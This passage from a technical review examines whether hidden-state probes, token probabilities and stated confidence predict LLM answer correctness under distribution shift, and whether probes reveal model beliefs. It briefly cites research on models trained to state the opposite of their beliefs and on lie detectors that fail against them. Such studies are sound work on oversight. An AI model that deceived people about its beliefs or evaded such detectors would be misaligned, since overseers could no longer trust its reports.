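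Prompting changes the hidden states that a probe uses. Srey and colleagues asked models to answer directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after full step-by-step reasoning. On two multiple-choice datasets, the probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, even though the models' accuracy didn't fall. Full reasoning recovered some of the loss, and on MATH-500 it improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance. These tests were all in-domain, so they don't show how prompting affects transfer.

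Poulis and colleagues tested transfer between prompts, but only for statements they supplied. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, and the loss was sharp in some layers for simple facts. Changing the prompt after training a probe is therefore risky, even if the subject stays the same. Asking the question in both training and testing improved transfer: a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities with bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with the question.

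### Why in-domain validation misses these effects

Developers usually choose a probe's layer or regularization penalty by testing candidates on held-out examples from the training dataset, and these examples share the dataset's quirks. Suppose one probe uses a general sign of correctness and has an AUROC of 0.80 on every dataset, while another uses a quirk of the training dataset and has an AUROC of 0.82 there but 0.50 elsewhere. Developers who validate on the training dataset would tend to choose the second probe, and a larger validation set would make them more likely to do so.

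In-domain results can fail to show how well a probe will do on other data. The early-layer probes that fail on negation are nearly perfect in-domain. In Xi and colleagues' tests, about 40 probes did almost equally well on TriviaQA but differed widely in calibration on other questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes transferred poorly between tasks, even though their regularization penalty had been tuned by cross-validation on the training set. For this reason, Stacey and colleagues argue that more in-domain tuning is unlikely to make probes much more robust.

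A held-out dataset reveals some of the differences, such as the weakness of the last layer, but others only show up on a held-out task. Validation on another dataset of the same task would favour the lookback ratio, which is near chance when the task changes. In ProbeDrift, a change of dataset wouldn't reveal the difference between using the last answer token and averaging over all tokens. A developer who expects new tasks therefore needs to hold out at least one whole task, and preferably several, because results after a shift are noisy. The final test also needs data that wasn't used to choose the probe, or it will overestimate the probe's performance.

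### More examples or more datasets?

More examples of the same kind mainly improve in-domain performance. In the biography test, going from 64 to 256 training claims raised the linear probe's AUROC from 0.648 to 0.782 on biographies, but only from 0.581 to 0.620 on the other eight sets. When Stacey and colleagues quadrupled their training sets to 7,200 examples, the PRR on Llama rose from 0.36 to 0.40 on a new dataset and from 0.30 to 0.32 on a new task. The gain on the new task could easily be noise, because doubling the data had lowered the PRR there to 0.17.

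Training a probe on more varied data can considerably improve its accuracy on new tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a linear probe only on TruthfulQA. It classified 82% of answers correctly there, but only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks reached 69% on the same eight, even though its training included none of their tasks. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the gain came from the variety of the datasets.

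That probe also beat the answer's probability, which scored 61%. But Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a cut-off fitted on another task, so a probability that ranked answers well could still score badly if its scale differed between the tasks. The wrong answers were also selected by the researchers or written by other models, so the result is weaker evidence about a model's own errors.

Every training set in ProbeDrift is the same size, which makes the effect of variety easier to isolate. For probes trained on summaries and tested on short answers, using three training datasets instead of one raises the PRR from 0.32 to 0.35 on Llama and from 0.21 to 0.30 on Gemma. Probes trained on nine datasets do much better on SciQ than probes trained only on medical questions (0.57 against 0.27), but only slightly better on TriviaQA (0.48 against 0.46). The nine datasets include other short-answer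 datasets, so similarity to the test questions may explain the gain on SciQ just as well as variety does.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on city locations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Matching the training data to the test is therefore not always best, perhaps because simple statements give a clearer signal.

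A probe that does well after training on every domain is weaker evidence that probes work on new domains. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained only on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on other kinds of true and false statements, while probes trained on all the domains did well on each. One direction can therefore separate true from false statements in all of these domains, but a probe trained on only some of them might still miss that direction and fail on a new one.

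Training on varied data was not enough in the hardest transfer that Srey and colleagues tried. They trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven of their datasets, then used them to judge single claims in longer texts. The table gives the average AUROC on the eight sets of texts other than the training biographies.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
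| Last hidden state, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last hidden state, trained on seven datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal Variance, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Internal Variance, trained on seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy of token probabilities, untrained | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

Hidden-state probes trained on 256 claims from one kind of long text did at least as well as those trained on 7,000 varied short answers. Internal Variance transferred better, but it never beat entropy alone, which is one of its three inputs and needs no training. The other two inputs and the graded examples therefore added no measurable benefit here.

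The internal signals could come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3-4B processed Qwen3-8B's texts, a probe on Qwen3-4B's Internal Variance reached 0.687, about the same as with Qwen3-8B's own signals. When Gemma-3-12B processed them instead, the probe reached 0.643.

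## Can the readouts be combined or repaired?

Each available remedy solves only part of the problem. On short answers, a hybrid that shifts weight from the probe to MSP as the data become less familiar keeps the probe's advantage on in-domain data, but after a large shift it uses only MSP. Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence nearly as reliable as a probe, at least on questions similar to those in training. The most direct repair is to grade some answers from the new data. About a hundred graded answers are often enough to correct a probe's scale, but relearning how to rank answers usually takes several hundred or more.

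### Backing off to token probabilities

Stacey and colleagues built a hybrid, Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), that relies on the probe near its training data and on MSP elsewhere. It measures how far an answer's hidden state h lies from the training data by the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training hidden states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The distance therefore measures each deviation relative to normal variation, so a gap of 5 counts for more in an activation with a standard deviation of 1 than in one with a standard deviation of 20.

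HBO then ranks this distance among those of the N training examples. If the rank is r, then R = r / (N + 1) runs from near 0 for the closest answers to near 1 for the farthest. MSP gets the weight

w = min(1, R + 0.5)

and the probe gets 1 − w. The final score is the weighted average of the answer's rank by MSP and its rank by the probe. An answer with R = 0.25 gets three-quarters of its score from MSP and one-quarter from the probe. Any answer beyond the median training distance is scored by MSP alone.

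The table shows PRR for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, with two earlier hybrids by Vazhentsev and colleagues for comparison.

| Probe's training data | Probe | MSP | MSP as a probe input | MSP nearby, mixture far away | HBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
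| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

In-domain, HBO beats both of its components, so the probe and MSP must make partly different mistakes. Even there, if new answers are spread like the training examples, half of them lie beyond the median and the probe's average weight is only one-eighth. After the three larger shifts, HBO avoids the probe's losses but only matches MSP to two decimal places, probably because nearly every answer is past the median.

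The earlier hybrids show why the direction of the back-off matters. One adds MSP to the inputs of a trained probe, which learns from the training data how much to rely on MSP. The other uses MSP alone near the training data and mixes in a probe farther from it, so the probe only has influence where it is least reliable. HBO also starts from a better probe, which accounts for some of its lead.

Xi and colleagues saw a similar problem with learned weights. They fitted a logistic regression on TriviaQA that combined stated confidence, token probability, the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations in it. The combination raised Qwen3-14B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.825 for stated confidence alone to 0.858, but it lowered the average AUROC on three other datasets from 0.715 to 0.697.

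HBO's gain after the mildest shift is less certain than its in-domain gain. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of HBO. Without SciQ, HBO's lead over MSP after this shift falls from 0.04 to 0.02. On Gemma-2-9B, HBO scores 0.61 after this shift, below MSP's 0.64.

On long answers, HBO performs worse than the probe. In-domain, the probe has a PRR of 0.32 on both models, while HBO has 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma. MSP can't rank long answers, so shifting weight to it loses useful information. After a distribution shift, HBO's PRR is between −0.10 and 0.03.

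HBO also needs a batch of answers, because it averages ranks within the test set. A developer scoring answers one at a time could rank each against a stored batch of earlier ones, but Stacey and colleagues did not test this. The result is still a rank, not a probability, so developers need to calibrate it before using it to judge the risk of acting on one answer.

### Changing the model's features

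Another approach is to fine-tune the language model so that its hidden states represent correctness in a form that transfers better. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on an unchanged model with two versions that used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they trained about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In one version, they put the same small classifier on top of the adapted model. In the other, they asked the adapted model whether the answer was correct and used the probabilities of the two possible replies, which amounts to a trained form of P(True).

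One study trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, with its lettered options and as open questions. The ordinary probe beat the untrained scores on lettered options, but doing well on open questions required LoRA. The version with the prompt transferred better between formats, and after training only on lettered options, it did better on open questions than a probe trained on open questions. It performed about equally well across subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science.

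Part of this advantage may come from the choice of probe. Kapoor and colleagues probed the last layer, which loses far more performance after a shift than the middle layer does in ProbeDrift. Xi and colleagues probed a layer somewhat past the middle of an unchanged model, and their probe stayed well calibrated on new factual questions. LoRA also doesn't guarantee robustness. Obeso and colleagues' detector combines LoRA with a linear probe, yet on Llama's short answers in ProbeDrift it did only about as well as the ordinary probe does after a shift. The detector is meant to check single names, so this result is weak evidence against LoRA in general.

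Some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from recognising hard questions. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. It did about as well as the ordinary probe, but clearly worse than a model fine-tuned on the real answers.

Fine-tuning also doesn't ensure that the probabilities transfer. The next table shows Kapoor and colleagues' results on programming tasks, which differ greatly from the training data.

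| Model | Answers correct | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, LoRA and prompt | ECE, P(True) | ECE, LoRA and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |

The fine-tuned models rank programs much better than untrained P(True) does. But LLaMA-2's average confidence must have been between 43% and 50%, even though only about one program in 30 was correct.

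Each training run took about one to three GPU-days on a four-GPU machine. Calibration depended on a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's. Without it, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.299, while AUROC hardly changed. At inference, the system needs the original weights to answer and the adapted weights to score the answer, whereas an ordinary probe uses hidden states the model has already computed.

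### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

A probe can't help users who see only text, so Xi and colleagues used theirs to create training data. They sampled 20 responses per TriviaQA question from the reasoning model and replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score. In the York example, they changed 85 to 66 in both the final line and the sentence of reasoning that mentioned it, and left the wrong answer unchanged. A second model filtered out responses whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

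The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. "New" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified.

| Stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, Platt scaling fitted on TriviaQA | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| Trained on the share of samples that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on each response's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
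| Trained on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Replacing the scores accounts for nearly all of the gain in calibration. When Xi and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning with the original scores, ECE on the new datasets stayed at 0.522. The method also lowered ECE on Ministral-3-8B, from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 with question averages. Accuracy did not fall on either model.

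The probe's scores work better as training labels than the share of correct samples, which is surprising because that share is a more accurate estimate of how often the model gets a training question right. Xi and colleagues tested the order of the labels separately from their values. Labels with the probe's order and the observed shares' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the new datasets, while labels with the shares' order and the probe's values gave 0.233, so the order matters more than the values. They suggest that the probe's order is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the model's hidden states. The observed shares also reflect variation that the hidden states don't show, which the model can only memorise question by question.

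*ConfTuner* trains the model's stated confidence without a probe. It uses a proper scoring rule, a loss like the Brier score that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Because the training changes only the final stated confidence, that number can disagree with the reasoning. About 22% of responses also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

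A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's mistakes. Xi and colleagues found that both the model and the probe give high confidence to wrong answers that the model repeats consistently. The probe's scores were also far too low on mathematics, so training on them is unlikely to produce calibrated confidence in that subject.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) uses probe scores in a similar way, but applies LoRA to instruction-tuned models and focuses on ranking. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On new sets of short factual questions, AUROC was 0.757 (NQ) and 0.834 (PopQA). Larger models were harder to train. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap to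 the probe, and only when confidence was read from the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number. The best reported ECE, 0.042, required Platt scaling, so training alone doesn't remove the need for recalibration.

### Using the probabilities behind the number

Cacioli's use of token probabilities points to a cheaper repair. When a model writes "0.9", it also computes a probability for every other digit it could have written. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, average over those digits:

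c = P("1") + P("0") · E[d] / 10

The first term covers a stated confidence of 1. In the second term, E[d] is the probability-weighted average of the digit after the decimal point. The resulting average confidence can take any value from 0 to 1, so it breaks most of the ties that occur when a model keeps writing the same few numbers.

This repair raised the AUROC of an untrained Qwen3-8B from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 on code. Stated confidence may therefore have ranked answers poorly in earlier comparisons partly because it was reduced to one written number. The repair needs token probabilities but no graded answers. It improves calibration only slightly, with ECE on mathematics falling from 0.472 to 0.442.

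Fan and colleagues' main method, CREDO, goes further and trains such a probability directly during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. Earlier methods reward the model for writing a well-calibrated number, but sampling that number adds noise. If a model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Sampling also prevents training from adjusting the number by following the gradient of the error.

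CREDO replaces the number with two special tokens, H for high confidence and L for low. The confidence is the probability of H as a share of the two:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

where z_H and z_L are the scores the model computes for the tokens before turning them into probabilities. Training minimises the squared difference between c and a target halfway between the answer's own grade and the average grade of eight attempts at the problem. If six of the eight are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for an incorrect one. Although the two tokens come at the end of a written analysis of possible errors, the result is closer to a trained P(True) than to verbalized confidence.

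Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or code and tested it on both. The table shows results on mathematics. GRPO rewards only correct answers, while RLCR and DCPO also reward calibrated stated confidence.

| Training method | ECE, trained on mathematics | ECE, trained on code | Brier, trained on mathematics | Brier, trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.204 | 0.325 |
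| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.198 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.142 |

CREDO has the lowest errors in both settings, though its figures for training on mathematics come from one run and the others are averages over three. Its ECE rises only slightly after training on code. In the opposite direction, RLCR's ECE on code rises from 0.075 to 0.228 when the model is trained on mathematics, and Fan and colleagues report that CREDO again performs best. The training subject affects the answers as well as the confidence, so these comparisons don't isolate how well confidence transfers, the way ProbeDrift does for probes.

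A much simpler method came close to CREDO on mathematics. Fan and colleagues took a model trained only for correct answers and added a separate, probe-like classifier at the position where CREDO's confidence token would go. In-domain, the classifier had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO. The gap in ECE was larger on code, at 0.125 against 0.052. The classifier may be good enough in-domain for a developer who has access to the hidden states and isn't already planning to retrain the model. Fan and colleagues did not report how well it transferred.

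### How many new answers to grade

All of these methods learn from old data. Grading a sample of new answers shows which fault a readout has, and the number of grades needed depends on that fault.

If the readout still ranks answers well, adding a single constant to its log-odds may be enough to fix its calibration. For example, LLaMA-2's confidence in its programs had an AUROC of 0.80 but was on average more than 40 points too high. Grading a hundred programs would give an estimate of the true accuracy, 3.2%, to within about 2 points, enough to remove most of that error. Fitting the correction on data from before the shift is much less effective. In Xi and colleagues' study, stated confidence scores still had an ECE of 0.294 on new questions after Platt scaling on TriviaQA.

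Checking whether a readout still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones takes more graded answers. With 100 graded answers, half of them correct, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect that a probe has dropped from 0.85 to chance, but not to choose between a probe at 0.72 and token probabilities at 0.70. With 500 answers, the standard error is about 0.02. If only 3 of 100 answers are correct, the standard error is about 0.17, so the number of answers in the rarer group matters more than the total.

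If the ranking has failed, the developer has to train a new probe. Srey and colleagues found that probes on Qwen3-8B reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 graded answers from the same dataset, and that more examples brought only modest gains. But Lee and colleagues recovered less than half of the in-domain advantage on their hallucination datasets with 500 graded answers. Fine-tuning needs more graded answers than training a probe. Kapoor and colleagues got most of the benefit from 1,000 and saw smaller returns after about 5,000, but those answers came from a mixture of benchmarks, not from the new data.

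Even a well-trained new probe may not be worth the effort. On ProbeDrift's short answers, a probe trained with 1,800 grades from the test dataset's own training data did only slightly better than MSP on Llama and no better on Gemma. New grades are most useful for long answers, which neither MSP nor a probe trained on other data ranks well enough to be useful.

Long answers also take the most work to grade. The automatic graders in these studies compare each answer with a reference answer from the benchmark, but new questions from users rarely come with one, so someone has to establish the correct answer first. For a summary or a medical explanation, that may mean checking several claims to produce one training example.

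## What does the comparison show about what the model believes?

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without measuring what the model believes, because the probe's probabilities also depend on the graded answers used to train it. Better evidence that models encode knowledge they don't express comes from ranking several answers to the same question, but the size of that effect varies widely between models and tasks. A probe that fails under distribution shift can't serve as a general measure of belief, though the model may still have beliefs.

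### From a good prediction to a belief

Researchers often assume that a well-calibrated probe reveals what the model really thinks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* concludes from its probe's low ECE that the model has a well-calibrated internal confidence, which its stated probabilities distort. Miao and Ungar likewise write that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. The method in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same assumption, counting a statement as a belief of the model whenever a calibrated probe classifies it as true, even if the statement is false.

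The argument is that the probe's output is the model's own degree of belief, because the output depends only on the model's hidden state and predicts correctness well.

The first premise holds only once training has fixed the probe's weights. What a well-trained probe estimates is

p(h) = P(correct | h) in the training data

A calibrated probe's confidence for a hidden state h is the share of correct answers among training examples with hidden states like h, so it can change with the training data even when the model and h stay the same. In Yang and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b, a calibrated probe trained on GSM8K would give GSM8K questions an average confidence near 0.96, while the probe trained on SimpleQA must have given them less than 0.2. Both numbers describe the same model on the same questions, so they can't both be the model's degree of belief. In-domain calibration doesn't settle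 which one is, because each probe can be well calibrated on its own dataset.

A constant score can be well calibrated without using any information from the model. The forecasting probe's in-domain advantage also came mainly from the scale of its scores, which graded examples can supply.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a counterexample. Someone forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is reliably wrong. Suppose that when the uncle is 90% sure a share will rise, it rises 20% of the time. A forecaster who has kept records will say 20%. Both premises are true, since that forecast depends only on the uncle's view and is well calibrated, but the conclusion is false because the uncle believes nearly the opposite.

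The uncle's 90% is badly calibrated, but he is honestly reporting what he believes. A model's stated confidence could likewise be too high because the model is overconfident and has no better internal estimate.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the problem of scale by defining knowledge as ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

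K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations gives a significantly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. As with a within-question AUROC, recognising hard questions doesn't raise a probe's K.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name includes the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores:

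| Answer | Grade | MSP | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Correct | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best output score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing by MSP.

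This is much better evidence of unexpressed information than a difference in ECE, but it doesn't measure degrees of belief. In the Volvo example, the probe meets the definition of perfect knowledge even though it gives "Volvo", a correct answer, a probability of only 8%. The probe was also trained on the same four kinds of question, while the output scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues left out stated confidence because it did poorly in early tests.

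On another task, most of the apparent hidden knowledge was in the token probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.887 without any training. The "YES" score was always higher, but moving the cut-off for the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference.

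K doesn't use a cut-off, so a badly placed one can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. But Villuri and colleagues' experiment shows why comparing a probe with the model's words is not enough to establish what the model believes. It also shows that a probe can succeed without detecting the judgement it seems to detect. A probe still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises, which means that much of the signal came from how plausible each conclusion was by itself.

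Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found much less information for a probe to use. They first reproduced an earlier result in which probes on Llama-2-7B classified prepared statements on new topics with about 83% accuracy. They then had Llama-2-7B and an older model, OPT-6.7B, answer TriviaQA questions ten times each, and for each model kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged between 55% and 60% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

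Selecting questions this way removes most of the benefit of recognising hard ones, so the result fits other studies in which probes performed weakly within questions. Servedio and colleagues take a mixture of right and wrong answers to mean that the model knows the fact but sometimes hallucinates. It could also mean that the model is guessing, in which case it may have no settled belief. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probe mostly on questions that the model was likely to know.

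### Information that isn't private to the model

If a probe reveals what a model believes about its own chance of success, that model's hidden states should predict its success better than another model's do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predicted whether a model, such as Llama, would answer a question correctly. The probes used hidden states from the question alone, taken either from Llama or from another model.

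Across the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's hidden states could help predict another's results. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions, each model's own hidden states gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative. On mathematics questions, they still had no consistent advantage.

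The small advantage on factual questions is consistent with each model having its own memory of particular facts. But these probes mostly used information about the question that another model's hidden states also contained. A Gemma probe predicts Llama's errors without measuring Llama's beliefs, so a similar AUROC from a Llama probe is little evidence that the Llama probe measures them.

### What a belief would have to do

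Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, paraphrases and logical combinations.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
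- **Use:** the model draws on it, in a way suited to a belief, when producing its output.

Comparisons of calibration and ranking mostly test accuracy, which isn't enough to show what the model believes. In Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments on LLaMA-30B, probes trained on plain statements classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. More varied examples can rule out some such features, but "true" is difficult to separate from "true and commonly believed" using statements whose truth researchers can confidently label.

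Training without labels doesn't solve this. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. A second part of the loss penalises uncertainty. For probabilities p and q, the total is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, so training favours extreme probabilities regardless of the model's degree of belief. In these tests, the probe's accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and in two of the three layers it had mainly learned which statement contained a negation.

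Newer results give more support for belief-like representations. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They found high accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and directions that worked across subjects after training on varied data. Moving activations along those directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports the use standard. However, these probes track whether statements are true. Believing that Paris is in France is different from believing that one's next answer has a 70% chance of being right.

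Showing that a model uses a decoded belief is also the hardest standard to meet. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models on the behaviour of an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Probes could decode such beliefs from the hidden states, but how far the decoded beliefs diverged from the assistant's did not significantly predict how far the models' choices diverged. So the study doesn't show whether the models used the decoded beliefs at all.

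### What failure under shift adds

A probe's failure on new data is evidence against uniformity, the condition that it measure belief the same way across subjects. If a probe trained on trivia assigns far too little confidence to correct mathematical answers, its output can match the model's degree of belief in both subjects only if the model really is that doubtful about mathematics. Calibration alone can't rule out such doubt, but doubt is a poor default explanation because the probe's output depends on the data it was trained on.

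The failure doesn't show that the model lacks a belief about the new questions, because a new probe trained on them may succeed. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth using different representations for different subjects. It would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. If researchers learned to predict where each representation was, a more elaborate method could still meet the uniformity standard.

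A successful new probe has the same limitation as the old one. It shows that the hidden states contain usable information about the new answers, but the probe was again fitted to grades to turn that information into probabilities. Good transfer isn't conclusive either. It makes it less likely that the probe relies on an accidental feature of one dataset, but the probe may still rely on signs of difficulty, which can transfer too.

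A better test uses models whose beliefs researchers have established separately. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations and on token probabilities had improved with model capability when models were prompted to lie, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that judged the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

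### Token probabilities and stated confidence

There is a strong case that the model uses its token probabilities, because it generates its text from them. But in the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" has an MSP near 0 and a P(True) of 0.980, so reading both scores as beliefs would imply that the model holds opposite beliefs about one answer. P(True) is closer to a judgement about the claim, but it is also 0.980 for "BMW Group". The two answers can't both be right, so these P(True) values aren't coherent degrees of belief.

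*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that P(True) is not a probability of being correct until researchers recalibrate it on labelled examples. Its scale then depends partly on the labels, which is also the problem with probes. So although token probabilities rank short answers better after a shift, which makes them the more robust predictor, they are not necessarily the better measure of belief.

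Stated confidence is at least a claim about correctness, but its failures under shift are just as ambiguous. A model that states 90% on every dataset may be overconfident or may be repeating a habitual number. The near-perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence don't show which explanation is right, since an overconfident model could have both directions.

A model's choices offer evidence about what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether a nearly rational decision-maker with the model's stated probabilities could make the same choices. If the stated probabilities capture everything the model believes, its choices should give no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model states a 70% chance of rain every day but recommends an umbrella only on some days, and it rains more often on those days. Its choices then reflect information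 missing from the stated 70%.

Stated probabilities from strong models do well on a related test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers an underlying belief from many of a model's responses about the same case, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. It retains over 90% in the best models and much less in weak ones. This method can't detect information that never affects a model's responses, though a probe might. Even so, a strong model's stated probability may be a good guide to the belief behind its behaviour, even when a probe predicts its errors better.
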